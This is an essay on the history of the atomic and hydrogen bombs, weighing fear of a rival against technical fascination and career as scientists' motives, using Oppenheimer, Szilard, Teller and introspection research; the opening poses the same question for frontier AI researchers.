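# Technical fascination or fear of a rival: what kept weapons scientists at work, and what keeps AI researchers at work

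## The question and how a motive can be tested

Scientists who built nuclear and biological weapons have usually given the same reason: an enemy might have built the weapon first. Many kept working after that enemy had lost the war or turned out to have no serious programme. Some of the scientists, and several historians, have concluded that other motives mattered more, such as the appeal of the problem, a career or the company of able colleagues. The same question about motive now arises at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), whose leaders have warned about what they are building. It would arise again if a government moved such work into a secret project, a state-run or state-controlled programme whose staff may not disclose what they do.

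The rival threat is the belief that an enemy or competitor will build the weapon or system first, given as a reason to build it. Technical fascination is the pull of a hard and elegant problem, together with the wish to see whether the solution works. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, spoke of what is "technically sweet". A scientist who says "we had to, or they would have" is appealing to the rival threat. That reason is hard to dispute while the rival is still competing, but it becomes puzzling if the scientist keeps working after the rival drops out.

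### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bomb supplies most of the evidence. The main dates in the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* run as follows:

- **December 1938.** The German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei.
- **August 1939.** Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Roosevelt that chain reactions in uranium might lead to very powerful bombs, and that German physicists are working on uranium. Germany invades Poland a month later.
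- **August 1942.** The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, better known as the Manhattan Project, to build the bomb. In November its head, General Leslie Groves, picks Los Alamos in New Mexico as the site of the laboratory that will design it.
- **7 May 1945.** Germany surrenders.
- **16 July 1945.** Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test.
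- **6 and 9 August 1945.** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan surrenders five days after the second.
- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **31 January 1950.** President Truman orders faster work on a hydrogen bomb.

Einstein's letter had pointed to German research as grounds for concern. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, leaving no German government to build a bomb, but Los Alamos still finished its own. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left in late 1944, is the famous exception among the scientists. The project continued after the war, and the National Park Service dates its official end to August 1947 and counts more than 130,000 employees in all.

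The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to set it off. The physicist Edward Teller led a small group that studied it at Los Alamos during the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), work went slowly from 1946 to 1949, mainly because nobody could study fusion in bulk without a full-scale nuclear explosion. Most physicists at the laboratory worked on better fission bombs, which were much easier to test.

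News of the Soviet bomb in September 1949 changed the politics at once. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel under Oppenheimer that advised the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October and opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although it thought the chance of success within five years was better than even. Truman went ahead, but the physicists still had no design that would use a relatively small fission explosion to burn a large mass of fusion fuel. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising one in March 1951. In June, a group including several committee members heard the idea in Oppenheimer's office at Princeton and immediately judged it sound. The first test, in November 1952, yielded ten megatons.

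### Joining, staying and explaining afterwards

A joining motive leads a scientist to join a project. A staying motive, which may be different, keeps the scientist there. A later justification is a reason someone gives for conduct that it did not cause or sustain.

The same person can start work out of fear of a rival, continue out of technical fascination, and later cite the fear to justify having continued. A physicist might arrive at Los Alamos in 1943 because she fears a German bomb. By the spring of 1945 she is deep in a calculation, her friends all live on the same mesa, and she badly wants to know whether the device will work. She hardly thinks about Germany. Twenty years later an interviewer asks why she carried on, and she answers that the Germans would have built the bomb if the Americans had not. Her answer accurately explains why she came in 1943, but it is a later justification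 for staying in 1945, even if she believes it.

Her case is simple because she had a single motive at each stage. Often, though, a choice is overdetermined, meaning that several motives operate together and any one of them would have been enough. Suppose a man takes a job in another city because it pays more and because his mother lives there, and either reason alone would have moved him. His employer then cuts his pay to what he earned before, and he stays. This doesn't show that he never cared about the salary, since he would have taken the job for the money had his mother lived somewhere else.

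For the same reason, leaving and staying are not equally informative. If a scientist leaves on learning that the rival has dropped out, and nothing else has changed, then the threat was necessary to keep that scientist at work. If the scientist stays, then something else was sufficient by that date. Staying does not show that the threat was a pretext, or that it would not have kept the scientist at work by itself. Testing whether fear alone is sufficient would require studying people who found the problem boring.

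### Why a scientist's own account is weak evidence

The classic reason to distrust what scientists and researchers say about their own motives comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On this account, people who are asked for a cause work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice and report that.

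Their best-known demonstration was accidental. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they had tried and failed to sway shoppers with the smell of garments, but they found that position affected people's choices. Fifty-two passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

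Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. A more serious objection concerns what the stocking study measured. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first raised it in 1978, and Newell and Shanks restated it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she will always choose the rightmost one. She is telling the truth when she says she judged by quality, because position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody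 would say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused being aware of making a decision with knowing what caused it.

Newer experiments offer more support for introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make a hundred choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with the estimated ones. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also described their own choices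 more accurately than outsiders who had seen every choice. These results make it difficult to maintain that people are generally unaware of their reasons.

A weapons scientist's memoir is much weaker evidence of motive than the reports in these studies. The participants reported soon after choosing, with a list of the possible factors in front of them and little to be ashamed of in the answer. Newell and Shanks ask researchers to measure awareness during a decision or as soon as possible after it, and a memoir can come thirty years late. Memoirs would be hard to interpret even if the scientists remembered well. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause correctly when it is both conspicuous and plausible, as the German threat was in 1943. A scientist moved by that threat would name it, but a scientist moved by something else very probably would too, so naming it does not show that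 it was the motive.

The influence of colleagues has the opposite problem, since people seem reluctant to report it. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress as the number of other witnesses grows. Whether Latané and Darley asked subtly, directly, tactfully or bluntly, their subjects persistently denied that the other people had made any difference.

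The sociologist C. Wright Mills had given a different reason to be suspicious of stated motives in 1940. He was less interested in what goes on inside a person than in when people talk about motives, which is typically when somebody has questioned their conduct. He argued that each social setting has its own vocabulary of motive, a stock of reasons that its members will accept, and that speakers choose reasons that suit their audience. A committee of Congress would accept "the Soviets would have had it first" from a weapons scientist. It would be scandalized by "it was a lovely problem", though physicists consider that high praise.

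A confession of fascination is some evidence of a scientist's motive, since it does the speaker no credit, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. By Mills's argument, a physicist who tells a hall full of disarmament campaigners that the work carried him away is also offering them a motive they are ready to accept. Mills also thought that stated motives could affect what people do. People ask themselves beforehand what they could say if challenged, and may hold back if they have no good answer. The rival threat could therefore matter even to a scientist who was not driven by it, because it gave him a justification for continuing work that attracted him for other reasons.

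### Four tests

People can adjust their words to an audience more easily than their conduct. Three of the available tests compare what scientists did under different conditions, and another compares what they said at different times.

The most direct way to test a motive is to see whether scientists stop or leave once they learn that the rival threat has gone (the threat-removal test). This works only if they learn that it has gone, are free to leave, and have no new rival to replace the old one. The summer of 1945 only partly meets these conditions. Japan fought on until August, which gave people a reason to finish the bomb other than the fear that an enemy would have it first.

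Another approach is to hold the threat constant and change the technical problem. The hydrogen bomb comes close to a natural experiment. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb in both October 1949 and June 1951, but between those dates scientists found a promising solution to a problem that had blocked the hydrogen bomb. If they warmed to the project over those months, the new design is an obvious possible reason. So is the Korean War, which began in June 1950 and made the Soviet bloc look much more dangerous. A variation is to ask whether a duller solution would have answered the same threat. The physicist Hans Bethe, who opposed a crash programme, suggested that a straightforward extension of existing fission designs would yield a much bigger bomb. He was right. In November 1952, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the United States exploded a pure fission weapon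 of roughly 500 kilotons, nearly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Someone moved by fear alone had no reason to prefer the more elegant fusion design unless it provided extra safety. The two sides can still argue over whether it did, because the fusion device tested two weeks earlier was about twenty times as powerful as the fission weapon.

Another test is to compare programmes that faced a strong rival with those that faced a weak one or none. But countries also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of a rival hard to isolate. Where the state punishes people for leaving, for example, staying is weak evidence of what they wanted.

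Three views of the scientists' motives lead to different expectations.

| Main motive | The threat goes away | The threat stays, the problem changes | Programmes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival threat | Scientists stop or leave soon after they learn of it | Effort stays level | Effort follows the apparent strength of the rival |
| Technical fascination | Scientists stay until the device works, then lose interest | Effort rises when an elegant solution appears and falls when the work turns routine | Effort follows the interest of the open problems, with or without a rival |
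| Organisation and career | Scientists stay while posts, money and colleagues last | Little changes unless budgets or posts change | Effort follows funding, status and the difficulty of leaving |

Staying on after the threat has gone is evidence against the view that fear was indispensable, but it does not distinguish fascination from career as a motive, since either would keep people in place. Once the device works, a scientist motivated by the problem should drift away, while one motivated by the post should remain as long as it exists. What people did in the months after August 1945 is therefore as informative as what they did in May.

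The remaining test compares accounts that the same person gave at different times. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. They recorded high school students' views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students in discussion groups with a persuasive confederate who argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it. None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

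If people can forget an opinion within two weeks, a physicist's memory in 1975 of what he felt in 1945 deserves little trust, and letters, diaries and minutes from the time should carry more weight. A reason that first appears in memoirs may be a later justification, but wartime papers have gaps too. Army censors read the mail at Los Alamos, so a scientist with doubts about the bomb could hardly put them in a letter home.

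## The view that fear of the rival was the motive

People who hold this view see the American bomb as an essentially defensive project. A few physicists, most of them refugees from Hitler, realised that a bomb might be possible and had good reason to think that their former colleagues in Germany had realised it too. They could not accept a world in which only Hitler had one. Einstein wrote in 1950 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I never would have moved a finger" (*Out of My Later Years*, quoted in CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets*, 2019). A contributor to Europhysics News (2007) wrote of the "veritable terror" that moved Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Teller, Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and dozens of others who had known Nazi brutality at first hand.

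### What the refugees knew

Szilard was teaching in Berlin when Hitler took office in January 1933. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he kept two packed suitcases in his room and took a nearly empty train to Vienna around the first of April. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and Nazi guards stopped it at the frontier and questioned everyone. His friends had expected civilised Germans to resist anything really rough, but Szilard had noticed that Germans who considered opposing something asked what good it would do, concluded that they would only lose their influence, and did nothing. Believing this, he could hardly count on German physicists to refuse to build a bomb.

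Frisch, an Austrian, lost his post in Hamburg in 1933 under the German racial laws, according to Atomic Archive's *Otto Frisch (1904 - 1979)*. His aunt Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin, stayed until 1938. After a colleague denounced her, she escaped through the Netherlands to Sweden, carrying a diamond ring that Hahn had given her to bribe the border guards, according to Inference. That winter in Berlin, Hahn and Strassmann found the effect that Meitner and Frisch, in Sweden, recognised as fission. The refugees therefore knew that the discovery was German and how able the people who had made it were.

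Szilard, though, began working on the nuclear chain reaction before there was a rival to fear. He thought of it in September 1933 while crossing a London street, irritated by a newspaper report that Lord Rutherford had called atomic energy moonshine. Hardly anyone else took the idea seriously, and he pursued it for five years, mostly without support. When he heard about fission in January 1939, his first thought, according to a draft outline for his memoirs, was "H. G. Wells, here we come!" Wells, the novelist, had imagined atomic bombs in 1913. Szilard wrote that he was then obsessed with finding out at once whether fission released neutrons, which a chain reaction would need, and with getting laboratories in America, Britain and France to keep the answer from the Germans.

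Curiosity would explain Szilard's experiment but not his effort to keep the result secret. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, on 3 March 1939, saw that fission released neutrons. He then argued for weeks against publishing, even after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had published their own result. He had good reason to publish, since he had no permanent position and this was the most important finding of his career. It is hard to think of a motive for holding it back other than the one he gave, which was fear that Germany would build a bomb.

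The contributor to *Europhysics News* lists Fermi among the terrified, but Fermi behaved quite differently. By Szilard's account, he answered the first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, and wanted to publish. In the winter of 1939–40, while the two men waited for government money, he turned to cosmic rays. Szilard is not a neutral witness to their quarrel, but his account is a reason not to attribute one state of mind to a whole generation of émigrés.

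### Two documents from before the project

Two papers from 1939 and 1940 were written before anyone had a bomb project to justify, so they cannot be later justifications, as memories of fear could be.

Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which Szilard drafted, is less alarmed in tone than its reputation suggests. Most of it concerns chain reactions, supplies of uranium ore and the need for research money, and it describes powerful new bombs as conceivable but "much less certain" than the chain reaction itself. It mentions Germany only at the end, where it gives two pieces of circumstantial evidence. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German foreign ministry official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American work on uranium.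 The letter's origin suggests that the concern about Germany was more than a way to get funding. Szilard and Wigner had first gone to Einstein because they wanted to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo, and that warning would have brought them no research money.

The British document is better evidence. Frisch and Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would explode (the true figure is considerably larger). They then set out in plain language what followed. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned roughly like this:

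1. The theoretical data are all in print, so Germany may well be developing the weapon, although there is no information that it is.
2. No shelter would protect people against it on a large scale.
3. The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb.
4. Separating enough uranium takes months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb.
5. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never means to attack with the weapon.

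Much of what the two physicists wrote makes sense if they were worried about Germany, but they would probably have left it out if they had only wanted a laboratory and had chosen the argument most likely to persuade a government at war. They warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for use by Britain. They proposed checking on German purchases of uranium and on the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes, and those enquiries could have shown that there was no threat. They also asked for secrecy, in case a rumour gave some German scientist the idea.

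With hindsight, Frisch described the danger of a German project as more definite than he and Peierls had in 1940, though the motive he gave was the same. When people later asked him why he had not dropped the idea, as they often did, he replied that some German scientists had very probably had it too. In their 1940 memorandum, he and Peierls called a German project "quite conceivable", but they also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet seen the point about uranium-235.

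### Compton's date

By 1942, Americans who had never been refugees also feared a German bomb. On 22 June, Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research. He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have their own.

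Compton had no intelligence about Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton simply assumed the Germans were as clever as the Americans and as aware of what was possible. Several of his colleagues added that the United States had been slow to start. On this reasoning, an equally able opponent who had started earlier would build the bomb first. Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but he wrongly supposed that they would draw the same conclusion from it. They judged the job too big to finish during the war and, at about the time he was writing, decided not to give it priority.

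Someone who estimates a rival's progress from his own becomes more afraid whenever his own work goes well. Wellerstein finds that American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans became convinced that they could build one themselves, although they had learned little new about Germany.

Wellerstein thinks that Compton's fear was both sincere and convenient, since it supported the memo's case for speeding up the American programme, which Compton wanted. Because his fear and his ambition did not conflict in 1942, the memo can't show how he would have behaved if they had.

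A more serious problem for this view is that the project's American leaders did little to find out whether they had a rival, which is strange if fear of Germany drove them. In March 1942 Bush reported, in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, that the country might be in a race, that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got, and that he had "taken no definite steps toward finding out". Roosevelt replied two days later, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), that the work should be pushed with due regard to time, and did not mention intelligence. General Groves appointed a group to investigate the German effort only in late 1943. The neglect was mostly above the level of the scientists, since Frisch and Peierls had asked for enquiries in 1940 and Compton asked for more intelligence in his memo.

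### What the threat paid for

The view is most persuasive as an explanation of why the United States paid for the bomb. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a history of the German uranium project, Walker argues that it is hard to imagine the United States putting so much labour and money into such a futuristic weapon without that project and credible reports of it. He concludes that without the threat of "Hitler's Bomb" there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

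Szilard's experience in October 1939 supports Walker. He asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite for an experiment on chain reactions. The director of research asked about practical applications, Szilard couldn't name any, and the company offered to sell him the graphite instead. Five days later he made his case to a government committee that Roosevelt had set up in response to Einstein's letter. The army's representative, a colonel, told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The colonel then told them they could have their $2,000, and the eventual grant was $6,000.

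That is a very small sum for averting a Nazi atomic bomb, and the timing is also a problem for this view. The refugees were as frightened in 1939 as in 1941, yet by Szilard's account nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference in the end. By early 1941 the American committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. The push came from Britain, where the MAUD committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. Its emissary, Mark Oliphant, brought the news to the United States, and in late 1941 Bush and his allies took the work away from the old committee. In November Compton's review put the cost of separating the uranium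 at $50–100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*; the whole project eventually cost about two billion dollars. When Roosevelt replied in January 1942, the country was at war with Germany.

So it took good news about feasibility, as well as fear, to get the project funded. This counts against the view less than it might seem to. The British had set up the MAUD committee because of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which two refugees in Birmingham had written out of fear of Germany, so that fear did influence Washington indirectly. By making an Allied bomb look practicable, the British also made a German one look practicable, and therefore a threat. According to the Energy Department's information office, OSTI, the project had gone from having too little money and no deadlines to having plenty of money and too little time by the spring of 1942, and the fear of being behind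 Germany added to the urgency.

Walker's argument, however, is about governments. Roosevelt had no interest in neutron physics for its own sake, and he almost certainly spent the money only because of the war. The people hired with it could have had quite different reasons for taking the job, since a government may build a laboratory out of fear and staff it with people who are mainly curious, patriotic or in need of work.

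### What people said about joining

Interviews from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Voices of the Manhattan Project* suggest that this is roughly what happened. In an article on why people joined, the museum's *Spotlight* sorts their answers under four headings: jobs, patriotism, scientific curiosity and fear of Germany.

Most workers did not know what they were making. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, he was told it was secret. Such workers could not have been afraid of losing a race for an atomic bomb, since they had never heard of one. Some came for the pay. Jerry Saucier, a reactor operator at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state, thought the better-than-average wages were the only incentive. Others came because of the war in general, and the enemy they named was often Japan.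 Dorothy Wilkinson went to Oak Ridge straight from high school because her brother had died on the battleship *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. She was certainly responding to an enemy, but she would have had the same reason to take other war work.

Only the minority who knew the secret feared a German bomb in particular, and the refugees among them expressed this fear most strongly. John Shacter, an Austrian chemical engineer at Oak Ridge, remembered working day and night because whoever got the bomb first would win the war. Rotblat, who was Polish, said he abhorred the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon, but joined because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using one. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned the same way. The fear also spread to people who were not refugees. Leona Marshall Libby, an American physicist who worked at Chicago and Hanford,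 recalled that the project's leaders had gone to school with the German physicists and were terrified of them, and that their "terror fed to us".

Other scientists who knew just as much talked about the work. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, compared it to the first steamship and the first aeroplane. Robert Christy joined the Chicago laboratory because he found it more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week at Illinois Tech, and moved to Los Alamos because he would have followed Oppenheimer, his former teacher, almost anywhere. Christy's testimony is particularly useful because he could respectably have said that the Germans might have built the bomb first, and he doesn't say so in the passage the museum prints.

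We can't tell from these interviews how common each motive was, because the speakers were looking back, in some cases over decades, and the museum chose quotations to illustrate its headings. But the interviews do rule out the simple view that everyone who understood the project joined it out of fear.

### From starting to continuing

Even if the refugees' fear was real, spread to others and persuaded governments to fund the work, it explains only how the work began. According to CERN Courier, Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

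By January 1944, even Szilard, the best witness for the view, had another reason to want the bomb quickly. That month he wrote to Bush urging him to speed up the work, according to a second history page from OSTI. He argued that unless someone used atomic weapons in the present war, the public would never grasp how destructive they were and would not accept the sacrifices that peace required. This argument applied whether or not Germany had a bomb. Szilard may still have feared a German bomb and wanted speed for both reasons. He recalled that "initially we were strongly motivated" by fear of the Germans, but that in the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he began to ask what the purpose of continuing was.

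Defenders of the view have a good reply for the period before that spring: nobody could yet rule out a German bomb. Groves argued this in January 1944 to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, after British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. He agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that the evidence was indirect and negative, that the Germans were reported to have enough raw material, and that their scientists had shown an early interest. As long as real possibilities remained, he wrote, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

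The reasoning is the same as for buying insurance. Let *p* be the chance that Germany is close to a bomb, *H* the harm that carrying on would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that carrying on would cause. Continuing is the cautious choice whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to break even, and no intelligence service in 1944 could honestly have put the chance lower than that. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, had made the same point to Fermi in 1939, when he objected that nobody should call a ten per cent chance remote if the outcome could kill them. Szilard noticed that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

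This is a strong justification for continuing into 1944. Many scientists also still felt the danger. The Franck Report, written by a committee of Chicago scientists in June 1945 and excerpted by the GRIMM gallery, describes "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. In July, Szilard and sixty-nine colleagues told Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that they had until recently needed to fear an atomic attack, and that Germany's defeat had averted this danger.

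But the insurance argument is not enough to show that fear was the motive. When the feared harm is large enough, the argument favors continuing almost regardless of the evidence about how likely that harm is. Wellerstein observes that for someone like Groves the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. The conclusion also depends on which dangers are counted. In his letter, Groves weighs the danger of stopping too soon but leaves out the danger that a finished bomb would be used on another target, or that other countries would copy it, which was what worried Szilard by 1945. And a physicist who had not thought about Germany for months could make the argument as sincerely as one who constantly feared a German bomb.

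After the war, the government made use of the refugees' fear. It slipped copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of how the bomb was made. Wellerstein calls this a sort of self-justification, since it would be hard to argue against a bomb that a famous pacifist had thought necessary. Einstein had played no part in the work after 1940, and in late 1941 Bush had decided not to bring him in, partly because he thought Einstein politically unreliable. The letter had helped to obtain $6,000 for graphite and a few experiments. It now served as a public defence of a two-billion-dollar weapon that the United States had used against Japan rather than Germany, the country the refugees had feared.

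## The view that the problem itself was the motive, and what Oppenheimer meant

At a closed hearing in Washington on 13 April 1954, Oppenheimer tried to explain why better technical knowledge would have changed his advice on the hydrogen bomb. If something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this was also true of the atomic bomb, since he did not think anybody had opposed making it. The remark is now a standard quotation for the view that scientists build weapons because they cannot resist a good problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, used to paraphrase it when people asked about the dangers of his work.

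### What he was explaining

Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he was a security risk. In November 1953 William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. In his edition of the hearing's transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg (2002) argues that the administration was less worried about a real danger to security than about what Senator Joseph McCarthy would say if it did nothing. Some of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relations, and others concerned the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed in 1949. His accusers alleged that he continued to obstruct the bomb's development after Truman ordered it, partly by keeping other scientists away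 from the project.

Oppenheimer made the remark while his own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him, during a long account of the General Advisory Committee's meeting of October 1949. He said he found it hard to imagine that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951. He was guessing how the committee would have advised the government with that knowledge, not describing how it felt to design a bomb, and he admitted that some of his colleagues might disagree.

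Three days later the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked whether Oppenheimer's concern about the bomb had grown as it became more practicable. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was true of his concern about developing it. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so it was possible to argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the problem of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

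This is puzzling, because Oppenheimer had also insisted that the committee did not oppose the bomb for technical reasons. Its members had thought success within five years more likely than not. He said they objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought nobody could make it. A better design does not make a weapon less terrible, so it is hard to see why the new design should have changed their advice. Perhaps the physicists found it so attractive that they disregarded their own objections. Knowing what was wrong with the old design helps in judging that explanation.

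### A fuel that would not stay alight

The early Super looked simple on paper. A fission bomb would heat a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and the reaction spread through the rest of the fuel. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate, explains that the idea was attractive because deuterium cost cents per gram, while the material for fission bombs cost hundreds of dollars, and because only the amount of fuel limited the size of the explosion.

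The difficulty was keeping the fuel hot. Fusing deuterium in this way takes a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, and by February 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos feared that the fuel would lose its heat to radiation too quickly. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the temperature needed, but tritium was extremely hard to produce. The prospects looked much worse in 1950, when Ulam's calculations showed how difficult it would be to ignite the fuel. He and Fermi then found that a reaction in deuterium would probably die out even after it started.

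Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. By the summer of 1950 the reactors to make it were expected to cost a quarter of a billion dollars. In November Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that the country might have to give up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb.

In a secret report of 9 March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed using the fission bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density, whereas earlier designs had used it to heat the fuel. Teller realised that radiation from the fission bomb could do the compressing, and Bethe later counted this and the usefulness of high densities as two discoveries. Many of the old obstacles disappeared together, and by early April Teller had on paper a new type of bomb that was, in theory, practical, fairly cheap and almost unlimited in power. A physicist might well call such a solution sweet,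 since one change of approach had dealt with several problems that people had been working on separately.

### Teller's war and Ulam's conscience

The best evidence for technical fascination comes from people who preferred the harder problem when the threat required the easier one. When the physicists first discussed fusion weapons in 1942, they thought a fission bomb would be so easy to assemble that they could put most of their effort into the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein write that the physicists found fusion more difficult and more interesting. None of the physicists yet saw an ethical difference between the two weapons.

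The others soon learned that the fission bomb was hard enough, but Teller kept working on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, very much wanted his help with the fission bomb. With Bethe's and Oppenheimer's approval, Teller instead spent nearly the whole last year of the war on the Super. A hydrogen bomb needed a working fission bomb to set it off, so this work could not help beat Germany to the first atomic weapon. If fear of a German bomb had determined what Teller worked on, he would have helped Bethe.

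Teller may have been thinking about later rivals. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, they could not prevent it. By 1950 he was openly comparing Stalin with Hitler. Ulam recalled that the bad results of that year once drove Teller to tears, but he might have cried because he loved the failed design or because he thought his country needed it. His wartime choice is more informative, because he made it while the Soviet Union was an ally and Germany was still fighting.

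Ulam described a purer interest in the problem. He wrote that he had never had moral doubts about the work, because he "did not feel it was immoral to try to calculate physical phenomena". To him, whether the bomb was worth having was an entirely different question. But he too had other arguments. He thought people should not start projects that might lead to horrible ends, but that once such a possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real. One of his subsidiary reasons was his belief that the Russians would build hydrogen bombs anyway.

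### From a tortured programme to a sweet one

Most of the leading physicists did not return to Los Alamos when Truman gave his order in January 1950, which suggests that fear of the Soviets was not enough to bring them back. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, complained that men like Oppenheimer and Bethe lacked enthusiasm and that this influenced others. He listed Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, would not come as things stood. Wheeler eventually decided to set up a group at Princeton because, he said, the men would not come to the work.

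After March 1951, work at Los Alamos sped up, several former opponents helped, and open argument about whether to build the bomb died down. Galison and Bernstein call the new idea the real turning point for most of the scientists. The fascination view predicts this change, since the rival was the same but the problem had become attractive.

But the Korean War had meanwhile made the threat look worse, especially after China entered it in late 1950. The table uses Galison and Bernstein to date when individual physicists changed course. These dates help separate the effects of the war from those of the design.

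| Physicist or adviser | Before the new design | After it | What the timing suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Called the Super evil in October 1949; worked on it at Los Alamos after Truman's order | Continued part-time | The President's decision counted for more than the design |
| Bethe | Refused in February 1950; agreed to consult after war broke out in Korea | Joined the effort | War brought him in, and feasibility increased his commitment |
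| Wheeler | Joined in spring 1950, worried about Soviet power in Europe | Ran the Princeton group | The rival threat was enough |
| Rabi | Strongly opposed in 1949 | Consulted for the Princeton group | Either the war or the design |
| Conant | Opposed in 1949 | In June 1952 still called it "a bad business" | Neither was enough |

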